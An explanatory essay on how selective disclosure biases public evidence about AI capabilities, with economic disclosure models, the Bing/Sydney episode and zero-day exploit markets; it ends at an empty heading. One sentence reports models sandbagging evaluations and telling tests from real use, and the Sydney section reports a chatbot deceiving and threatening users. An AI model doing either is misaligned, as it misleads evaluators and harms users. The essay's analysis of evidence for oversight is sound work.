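# Selection Effects in the Public Evidence on AI Capabilities and Exploits

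## How evidence of an AI capability reaches the public

A selection effect is a bias that arises when the cases people observe differ systematically from the cases they do not. The public record on AI has this bias because it omits a good deal, and the omissions are not random. The record consists of everything an outsider can read or test: research papers, released models, security advisories, news reports, incident databases, and system cards, in which developers report a model's test results and risks. Legislators, forecasters and security teams work mostly from this record.

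The gap matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. A company can use such a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Developers also keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the model's results on internal tests.

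Computer security has dealt with hidden evidence for longer than AI research has, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break the software's security. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, and so is an exploit for it. Researchers who find a zero-day often practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker first and the public only after a patch or a fixed period, often 90 days. Many flaws then receive a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The vocabulary for language models also includes the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

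A finder who has to stay silent for a while can still prove the date of a finding by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the secret document. When the document is released, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the same text existed when the fingerprint was published.

### Five steps, with losses at each

A finding has to pass five steps before the public knows about it:

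1. The capability or flaw exists in some system.
2. Someone elicits or detects it.
3. Someone verifies it.
4. Someone chooses to disclose it.
5. Outsiders notice.

Some cases are lost at the start. A developer may replace a model or rewrite a piece of software before anyone has examined the old version, which leaves no record of what that version could do.

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts, computing budget or further training to get a model's best performance in a test. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which outsiders can't distinguish from inability. According to Bengio and colleagues, the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and whether the model has tools. A red team that finds nothing has therefore not shown that the risk is low. In experiments, some models have also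 underperformed during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

Verification also fails for more mundane reasons. A jailbreak may work once and never again, and it may take a chemist to see that a chemical recipe is wrong. Testing a dangerous capability can mean prompting the model to carry out part of a dangerous task. Outsiders also cannot rebuild a frontier model to check a claim about its training, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

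Whoever has a result decides whether and how to disclose it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies review research internally before publication, and how they can publish on a product's benefits while neglecting its harms. This can skew the public evidence without anyone fabricating results. When a social media platform reports a successful measure against hate speech, an independent researcher cannot tell whether it was the platform's first attempt or only the first that worked.

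*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, points out that the AI Incident Database leans toward visible and newsworthy events because it relies on media reports and public submissions. Technical vulnerabilities may not be reported promptly, because the vendor fixes them quietly or nobody has detected the attacker.

Public evidence about a capability may be missing because nobody tested for it or because somebody hid the result, and the difference matters a great deal. If nobody tested, the gap reflects how little testing took place, a regulator has no document to demand, and the remedy is more testing. If somebody hid the result, a document does exist, and the failure to disclose it may itself be informative (economists have formal models of when it is). In an intermediate case, a company avoids testing because it would rather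 not know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice that warns companies about engineers who mention a possible design liability in an email, since an opposing lawyer may later read it out in court. A firm that follows such advice never creates the document it might otherwise have hidden.

### Late, lost or withheld

Reporting lag is the time between when a finding is made and when it becomes public. It is the mildest way for a record to go wrong. Suppose AI companies run 100 tests for some dangerous ability in one year, 50 in each half. Ten tests in the first half have alarming results, and because models improve, 30 in the second half do.

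If every result appears after exactly six months, the public can read the first 50 results at the end of the year. Ten of them, or 20%, are alarming, while the true share for the year is 40%. The public record is out of date, but it will include the rest of the year's results in another six months.

Suppose instead that results come out without delay, but half of them go missing for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a researcher changing jobs or leaving a draft unfinished. About 50 results survive, and about 20 of those are alarming. The share of alarming results is still right, but the total is too low, and a reader who knows the loss rate can correct it by doubling.

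If the companies instead publish 54 of the 60 reassuring results and 10 of the 40 alarming ones, the public has 64 results, more than in either of the other cases, but only 16% of them are alarming. Waiting does not correct this distortion. To correct it, a reader would need to know both publication rates, which can't be worked out from the 64 published results.

The same arithmetic applies when companies want to show off a model. Suppose the 40 results are impressive rather than alarming, and the companies publish 36 of them and 15 of the 60 weak ones. Then 71% of the public results are impressive, and the public overestimates the model.

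Real cases can combine delay with selection by content. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the passage. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the newspaper that work showing weaker performance by Google's own models had stayed unpublished, as had work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither summary gives the number of papers involved, so the size of the effect is unknown.

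### Who holds the evidence, and what they want

Developers hold most of the evidence about AI capabilities, and they have reasons both to publish it and to withhold it. Publishing strong results attracts customers, investors and recruits, but it also helps rivals, may show attackers what to do, and creates documents that a plaintiff can use. The same finding can have all of these effects. News of a dangerous capability is both a warning about a model and an advertisement for it. In April 2026, for example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #16* that the AI company Anthropic was working with leading cybersecurity companies to patch thousands of zero-days that its model Claude Mythos had found.

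A developer's staff may disagree with its management, but saying so publicly can cost them money. Kevin Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company and was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity and would drop the clause. Most people in Kokotajlo's position had presumably signed.

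Exploit brokers buy zero-days and resell them, often to governments. A zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw, so brokers have almost no reason to disclose it. Governments are divided because intelligence agencies want to keep working exploits, while the agencies that defend hospitals and power grids want the flaws fixed.

Outside testers, such as academics and evaluation firms, build their reputations by publishing, and a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. Many also depend on a developer for access to the model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Customers want to know about every flaw in the products they buy, but a customer that has suffered a breach may not want its own clients to know. Criminals keep working methods secret unless they can sell them, so most of what the public learns about criminals comes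 from those who are caught.

### Bing Chat

Casper and colleagues use Microsoft as their example of selective disclosure. In February 2023, the company launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, and users soon found that it could be deceptive and aggressive, and even threaten them. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft patched the problem. Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to the behaviour.

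Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, led with engagement and a 71% "thumbs up" rate for the AI's answers. Further down, it acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the model could become repetitive or slip into an unintended tone, and it told readers that most of them would not run into this. The post does not cover the model's training or the earlier tests in India. The complaint that Microsoft "never published a report" therefore holds up, though it should mention this post.

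The India tests are more instructive. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Semafor found that the support agent who answered had no idea what the post was about. Gupta was a customer who had come across the behaviour by accident, and nearly everyone missed her public post for about three months. The Fortune article *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Ben Schmidt of the mapping firm Nomic pointed it out on social media on 20 February 2023, after the launch and the bad headlines. Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic.

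It is unclear whether Microsoft hid Sydney's disturbing responses or missed them. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, first wrote that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. His account suggests that nobody was looking, but it is hard to reconcile with a report in The Star (2023) that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix disturbing responses dating back to November.

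Facts about the model itself took about a year and a half to be reported, compared with three months for the chatbot's behaviour. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the Times that the India tests had used an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship, without prior approval from the safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly. Microsoft denied this, but looked again after the article appeared and confirmed both points, according to the updated version of Roose's article. A New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes found that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the India release to the company's own board during many hours of briefings.

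Public evidence can also disappear. The forum that held Gupta's complaint has gone offline, and in July 2025 Willison added a note to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) saying that only an archived copy remains.

### Waiting for evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues object to one version of this approach, in which regulators do nothing until the evidence of harm is strong. They argue that regulators who wait inherit the biases of whoever produces the evidence, and much of it comes from companies that regulation would affect.

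Selective disclosure is only one of the biases in the public evidence on AI. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can easily spot a model's openly bigoted statements and train them away, while subtler biases in its associations persist. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. For example, the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Some of the research also comes from AI developers themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by accepted papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

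Acting without evidence has risks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while delay leaves people exposed. A mistaken ban on some use of AI would deprive people of its benefits, and laws are slow to repeal.

Casper and colleagues grant much of this, but they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They say thin evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces the missing information. This seems right as far as it goes, and other documents support the general idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research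 Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers for more "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harms. The argument is weakest on the burden of unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible" next to the risks but do not measure.

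*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to regulators, somewhat qualifies their picture of industry influence. It found that business commenters cited less evidence of every type than others did, and it attributes the risk of capture to a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence. Companies also have other channels, including lobbying, so the finding does not rule out broader industry influence.

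A larger difficulty is that public evidence can also exaggerate capabilities and dangers, while Casper and colleagues write almost entirely about missing evidence of harm. A company seeking investors has reason to overstate what its model can do, and a tester gets more attention for a frightening result than for a dull one. A regulator who corrected only for concealment would mistake some advertising for evidence of danger.

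## What disclosure theory predicts about silence

Economists studied what buyers should infer from a seller's silence decades before the same question arose about AI developers. Their central result, known as unravelling, is that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by staying silent. Buyers assume the worst of a silent seller, so even the seller of a mediocre product does better by disclosing its true quality.

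### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may write anything true on the label, or nothing. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, they assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and writes the true number, even with no competitors and no prospect of meeting the buyer again, the conditions that give a seller the strongest reason to mislead.

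The argument also works for AI developers that have measured how dangerous their models are and want to look safe. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If all the developers stay silent, readers assume the average, 1/2, so every developer with a result below 1/2 gains by publishing. The remaining results lie between 1/2 and 1 and average 3/4, so developers below 3/4 publish too. The average for the rest rises to 7/8, then 15/16, and the process stops only when readers assume the worst of anyone still silent. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, takes Stanford students through the same steps using their own grades.

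*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Since the salesman can always reveal everything, he will never choose a report that makes the product look worse than it is, so the buyer's estimate is never too low. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average. If the estimates are right on average and never too low, they can never be too high either, so they must always be correct.

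Milgrom also looked at a buyer who has time to consider only a few pieces of data. The salesman can do well by reporting the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that anything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. Suppose a developer ran 30 comparable benchmarks and published its five best scores, the lowest of which was 70%. A reader should assume that the other 25 scores were 70% or less, but this inference is possible only if the reader knows that 30 benchmarks were run.

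Unravelling depends on strong assumptions: buyers can check what the seller discloses, disclosure costs the seller nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information. When all of these hold, a law that compels disclosure adds little to a law against lying. Much of the later theory is about how much silence remains when one of the assumptions fails.

### When publishing is costly

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as an audit fee or the value of what rivals would learn. Smith teaches a simplified version that can be applied to the danger scale. Suppose everyone knows that all developers have tested, but publishing hurts a developer as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous would. Developers then hide results above 0.8. Readers put the silent ones at 0.9, the average of 0.8 and 1. A developer at exactly 0.8 is indifferent between publishing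 and staying silent, because 0.8 plus the cost is also 0.9. With a cost of 0.2, developers would hide the worst 40% of results, and with a cost of 0.5, nobody would publish.

When there is a disclosure cost, traders can no longer tell whether a silent firm has bad news or has good news that isn't worth the cost of releasing, as Christina Zhu points out in slides on Verrecchia's paper. A developer with a result of 0.82 is safer than readers assume, but publishing would raise their estimate by only 0.08, which is less than the cost, so it stays silent.

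Disclosure can help attackers, so an AI developer might withhold the details of a test on biological weapons even if the result was fairly reassuring.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not change what the company earns. The cost of disclosure can't easily explain this. One explanation is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one can't prove that. Milgrom had suggested modelling this uncertainty but did not pursue it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analysed it further and found that it leads to partial disclosure.

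Suppose 120 developers each have one model, and the models' danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each developer has a 3/4 chance of having tested its model, so about 90 know their model's danger level and 30 don't. Readers know these odds but don't know which developers have tested. Publishing is free, and a developer that has tested publishes its result if that makes the model look safer than silence would.

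Suppose that developers hide every result above 2/3. Of the 90 that have tested, 60 publish and 30 hide. The silent group then consists of those 30 and another 30 that never tested. The hidden results lie between 2/3 and 1 and average 5/6, while the untested developers have an average danger of 1/2. The average for the whole group is 2/3, so a rational reader should expect a silent developer's danger to be 2/3. A developer that has tested therefore looks safer by publishing only if its result is below 2/3, so none has a reason to change its decision.

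The threshold can also be derived without guessing it first. Call it *t*, and call the probability of testing *q*. Untested developers make up a share 1 − *q* of the total and have an average danger of 1/2. Developers that hide a result make up a share *q*(1 − *t*) and have an average danger of (1 + *t*)/2. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so *t* must equal the average danger of everyone who is silent:

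$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + q(1-t)\cdot\frac{1+t}{2}}{(1-q) + q(1-t)}$$

Multiplying this out gives *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

$$t = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

With *q* = 3/4 the square root is 1/2, which makes *t* equal to 2/3. The table shows what happens at other values.

| Probability of testing | Developers hide results above | Share of developers silent | Share of developers hiding a result |
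|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.54 | 87% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 71% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 32% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 10% | 9% |

As developers become more likely to have tested, silence looks worse and the threshold for disclosure falls. Unravelling is complete again when all developers have tested, but it approaches that point slowly. Even when 99% have tested, those with the worst 9% of results can still stay silent and be mistaken for the few that haven't.

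The number of hidden results grows until three quarters of developers have tested, then shrinks. There are few results to hide when testing is rare, and few untested developers to hide among once testing is nearly universal. A campaign that raised testing from 25% to 75% would roughly double the share of developers hiding a result, although it would also produce far more published results.

A reader may not know how dangerous a result must be before developers hide it. Smith cites a finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) which, applied to the danger scale, means that the rational estimate is also the most pessimistic one that any pattern of hiding could justify. The silent group would average 0.65 if the 90 developers hid every result above 1/2, and also if they hid only those above 0.8. So a reader who is sure of the 3/4 figure never has grounds to put the average silent developer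 above 2/3.

Smith also shows that if results follow a normal distribution, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on the average that everyone expects. If the public already believes that one company's models are more dangerous than another's, that belief alone gives the first company no extra reason to keep quiet, because readers already assume correspondingly worse results when it says nothing.

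Jung and Kwon also describe how bad news from outside can lead a developer to publish a result it was hiding. Suppose an incident shows that a silent developer's model has a danger of at least 1/2. With the same 3/4 chance of testing, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 5/6. A developer that was hiding a result of 0.75 now wants to publish it, because the public fears something worse. If the test predates the incident, publishing the result also reveals that the developer had been withholding it.

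Whether cost or doubt explains a silence depends on what outsiders know. Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model may suit drug and biotech companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders can't observe. AI developers can be in either position. If a company has announced that it tests every flagship model for help with biological weapons, silence about the latest test suggests a high cost or a bad result. If nobody has publicly discussed a capability, the company may well not have tested for it.

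### Investors, rivals and regulators

In the examples so far, the whole audience has wanted the same thing. AI developers have a harder time deciding what to disclose, because investors reward capability, regulators may restrict a model for having too much of it, and rivals also see what is disclosed.

Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals from good news that attracts them. A firm that is ahead on a technology is willing to say so because rivals may give up, but a firm that has discovered unexpectedly high demand would rather not reveal it because rivals will enter the market. By this logic, an AI company should publicize a record benchmark score and withhold the training method behind it. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on "strategic" papers is consistent with this prediction.

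Darrough and Stoughton (1990), whose model Smith summarises, studied an established firm that fears a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, because the market looks attractive or entry costs little, the firm loses little by disclosing good news and publishes it to please investors. If the competitor's decision depends on what the firm discloses, the firm may withhold some or all of its information. The analogy with regulation is loose, but it suggests that a developer has the most reason to hide its results when they might lead to strict rules, and less reason when it expects those rules whatever it publishes.

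In Alfred Wagenhofer's model, also from 1990, an outside party can take a step that harms the firm, and it is more likely to do so when the firm's news is good. In some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate values.

An example with capability in place of danger shows why. Capability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and everyone knows that all developers have tested. Investors value a developer by its expected capability. A regulator restricts any model whose expected capability is above 7/8, and the restriction harms the developer as much as a drop in its valuation from 1 to 0. Developers above 7/8 therefore stay silent to avoid restriction, while developers below 3/8 stay silent to avoid a low valuation. The silent group contains three weak developers for every strong one, and its average capability is 3/8. That is far below the regulator's limit, so the regulator restricts none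 of them, including the quarter that are above the limit.

The public sees only results from the middle of the range. Its estimate of silent developers' results is correct on average but badly wrong for the developers that matter most.

The same example has a second stable outcome. If investors and the regulator both took silence to mean a result just over the limit, and the regulator acted on that belief, every developer would do better to publish. So how the regulator interprets silence partly determines how many developers stay silent.

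### Do people distrust silence enough?

All of these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion when a developer says nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. The experimenters also collected the players' beliefs, which helps to distinguish deliberate hiding from confusion.

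Unravelling was incomplete, as senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Naive readers can greatly change what the theory predicts. If everyone knows that all developers have tested, and no reader is naive, nothing on the danger scale should stay hidden. But if half the readers are naive and take silence to mean average danger, 1/2, a developer that cares about its average reputation will hide any result above 2/3. At that threshold, sophisticated readers infer an average danger of 5/6 from silence and naive readers infer 1/2, which averages to 2/3. The threshold was the same when one developer in four had not tested. If half the readers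 are naive and a quarter of developers are untested, it drops to about 0.58.

Players in a laboratory can learn what a silent sender was hiding and adjust. Worryingly, the public seldom finds out what a silent AI developer knew, and when it does, the news may come years later, as with the GPT-4 tests in India. Professional investors and regulators may be more suspicious than the players were, but they too seldom get to check their guesses. Writing about consumer markets, a column on the policy site VoxEU argued that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

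Companies also depart from the theory by disclosing more than it predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study that found voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often managers forecast it. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for candour. AI developers have similar motives, so a company that publishes an alarming result about its own model doesn't necessarily publish all such results.

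### Where AI developers fit the theory badly

Grossman's theory works best for claims like the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say exactly what would make that true. A released model's score on a public benchmark is fairly similar to the diamond's weight. The claim "Our internal model can't help anyone build a weapon" is more like the doctor's, since outsiders don't have the model and might not agree on what counts as help.

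These models leave out the problem of weak elicitation, which can lead to a truthful report of having found nothing. Such a report is neither a lie nor silence. Milgrom's proof also assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which he describes as an extreme form of verification.

Grossman's partial solution to this problem is a warranty. It is hard to verify how well a car is built but easy to see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer to cover breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full coverage. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for certain kinds of damage instead of trying to prove that its model is safe. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. Harm from an AI model also depends on who uses it, so a developer might refuse a full warranty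 even for a well-made model.

Dye's model also fits poorly because it leaves testing to chance, whereas a developer can decide not to test. In the worked example, that decision would be a mistake. An untested developer has to stay silent, and readers put its danger at 2/3. If it tested in private, it would have a two-thirds chance of a result worth publishing, with an average danger of 1/3. Otherwise it could stay silent, and readers would still put its danger at 2/3. Testing would therefore lower the average danger readers assign to it from 2/3 to 4/9. So if tests were free and developers could withhold the results, all of them would test, readers would know that they had, and unravelling would follow.

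Choosing not to test makes sense when tests are expensive or when the results are hard to hide. The legal advice that Casper and colleagues quote, about engineers who mention a possible design liability in an email, concerns the second case. A duty to publish every result can also discourage testing. Readers would then take silence to mean that there had been no test, and would estimate the danger of an untested model at 1/2. Their estimate after a test would also average 1/2, so even a small cost would deter the developer from testing. If a regulator restricted every model with a published danger above 7/8, testing would also bring a one-in-eight risk of restriction, which the developer could avoid by not testing. A duty to report results therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test.

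## Zero-day markets and government stockpiles

A zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of it, so its seller tries to convince one buyer and tells nobody else. Outsiders can't take this silence as a sign of poor quality, the way buyers do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, because someone with an excellent exploit is as quiet as someone with nothing to sell.

### Why sellers keep quiet

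Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can write a patch, and the exploit then works only on machines without the patch. That can still leave many victims, but Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, point out that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep up with their patches, and these are the targets they lose once a patch is released.

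D'Antoine (2026), who runs the offensive security firm Margin Research, writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that customers can't inspect an exploit before buying it, and that it may lose its value while they hesitate. Customers also can't easily tell whether the seller has already sold the same exploit to someone else.

Contracts deal with these risks through exclusivity and staged payment. Some of the best evidence comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from court records, leaks and news reports, lists several of the company's purchases. Hacking Team bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash player from a Russian developer, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000, paying half upfront and the rest in two monthly instalments. A later deal, for $39,000,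 split the payment 60/20/20.

Instalments work rather like the warranty in Grossman's theory. If the buyer can stop paying when the exploit stops working, a seller who knows that a patch is coming will be less keen on a contract that leaves half the money outstanding. Instalments also give the seller a reason to keep quiet about the exploit until the last payment arrives.

Toropov's deals were non-exclusive, so he could sell the same exploits again. Exclusivity costs more. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked for half a bitcoin for a non-exclusive copy of an exploit for Fortinet's network security devices, and one bitcoin for sole ownership. A buyer who pays double for sole ownership is paying the seller not to tell other customers about the exploit, as well as not to tell Fortinet.

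Brokers typically take a commission of around 15%, so they lose money if a flaw becomes public before the sale closes. A researcher could instead report the flaw to the software maker for a reward, but Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) say in *Taking Stock* that malicious buyers will almost always pay more, sometimes far more.

### Advertised prices and actual sales

Most of the exploit prices in circulation are offers. A broker announces the most it will pay for a way into an iPhone, journalists report the figure, and it becomes "the price" of an iPhone exploit. The compilation ranks its evidence by reliability, and its entries can show quite different things:

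| Type of evidence | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Court case | A Russian broker paid $1.3 million for eight stolen exploits | What one buyer paid one thief |
| Leaked contracts | Hacking Team paid $39,000 to $45,000 for Flash exploits | One buyer's prices and terms, up to 2015 |
| Leaked budget | The US National Security Agency (NSA) set aside $25.1 million for secret purchases in 2013 | Planned spending, but not the number of exploits |
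| Press investigation | The FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 to get into a locked iPhone | A single purchase, made public five years later |
| Broker's price list | The same Russian broker offered up to $20 million for a phone exploit | What the broker wants sellers to bring |

The court case concerns Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its closest allies. Williams stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero, a broker that supplies Russian buyers. The payments averaged about $162,000 per exploit. The compilation compares this average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and calls the more than 120-fold gap the most important data point in modern pricing.

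The Williams case shows that exploits change hands for far less than the headlines suggest, but it doesn't show what Operation Zero would pay for the item it advertised. The $20 million was the maximum for a complete phone attack that needs no action from the victim, while the eight exploits Williams sold may have been much more ordinary. He was also selling stolen goods, so he had little chance to seek competing offers.

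A better estimate comes from a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods. According to the compilation, the paper found that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. Published prices can also be too low. One vulnerability research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the list prices of Zerodium, then the best-known broker. Both findings can be true if brokers pay researchers less than the list price while governments pay specialist firms more.

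A single exploit may have no settled price. The security researcher Charlie Miller reported in 2007 that one US agency had offered $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000 for it.

Selection affects the confirmed sales too. A price becomes public when a thief gets caught, a company's emails leak or a seller talks, so competent and discreet traders are largely missing. The compilation acknowledges this, and adds that Western and Israeli deals dominate because courts and journalists there expose more of them. It contains no confirmed exploit purchase by Iran or North Korea, which could mean that they build their own or that their purchases haven't become public.

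### How long secrets last

Ablon and Bogart got rare access to data on a private stockpile of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The data came from an anonymous group they call BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. More than half of the underlying flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended in March 2016.

Some of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method from medical research that also counts patients who are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after initial discovery, with a quarter lasting no more than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

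They also write that any given exploit will probably live between 5.39 and 8.84 years. That can't be right, since half of all exploits fall outside even the interquartile range of 1.5 to 9.5 years. The narrower range makes sense only as the uncertainty about the average.

Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted just 1.4 years on average, which Ablon and Bogart take as a possible argument for developing exploits in-house. Lifespans might also be short because sellers keep their best exploits and sell those they have already sold elsewhere, but the data can't confirm that.

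Outsiders typically found and disclosed 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. The figure depends heavily on the period: it was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. It is also lower than the average lifetime of 6.9 years would suggest, since at a constant risk about 13% of exploits would expire each year. This may be partly because 5.7% is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, while the lifetime estimate covers only 127 of the exploits. For planning, 5.7% is probably best treated as a low-end estimate.

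Herr and colleagues studied the same question using public records. They collected more than 2,600 flaws reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, then counted how many had a second, independent finder. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

These figures come from a corrected version. The first version, from July 2017, relied on labels in Chrome's bug database that counted automatic reports and repeat reports by the same person as duplicates. In that version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate came from a thought experiment that they dropped from the October revision, so it can't be cited as a finding.

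The length of the observation period doesn't explain why 12.7% is so much higher than 5.7%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, so many flaws in this sample had only a short time to be found twice.

A better explanation is the difference in who was looking for flaws. Bounty hunters work on the same products at the same time, often with similar tools. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for years, and then Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. BUSBY's researchers, by contrast, may have been looking for different kinds of flaws than public researchers do. Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing often finds different flaws than manual analysis does.

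The samples were also selected differently. The Herr data include only flaws with at least one public finder, which favours flaws that are easy to find. BUSBY's sample consists of flaws that a skilled team chose to turn into exploits and keep. BUSBY also removed another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive, and those may well have been among its best-kept secrets.

Neither study can be used to detect the case that matters most for security, in which a second party finds the flaw and also keeps it secret. If American and Russian agencies held the same exploit for five years, it would be classed as undiscovered in the RAND data and would be missing from the Herr data. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries as a proxy for discoveries by an adversary, and call the underlying assumption weak. In a conference talk with the same title as the report, Ablon (2017) said that comparing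 several private collections would be ideal.

### What the US government says about its stockpile

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In 2014, after Heartbleed, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, published a list of questions to consider in these decisions, which Ablon and Bogart reproduce. Several concern the danger of leaving the flaw open, including how widely critical systems use the software, how much harm an enemy could do, and whether the government would notice someone else exploiting it. Others concern how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it.

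The list gives no weights, so an outsider can't tell from it how many flaws the government keeps. The number could vary enormously, because one of the questions on the list is how likely someone else is to discover the flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock. It also cites the security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who argue that the process is badly equipped to answer such questions.

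When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, outsiders got a small sample for estimating how often others rediscover stockpiled flaws. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rediscovery rate of 20%. They warn against relying on this figure because outsiders don't know how many flaws the NSA held or how these five compared with the rest.

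### Exploits caught in use

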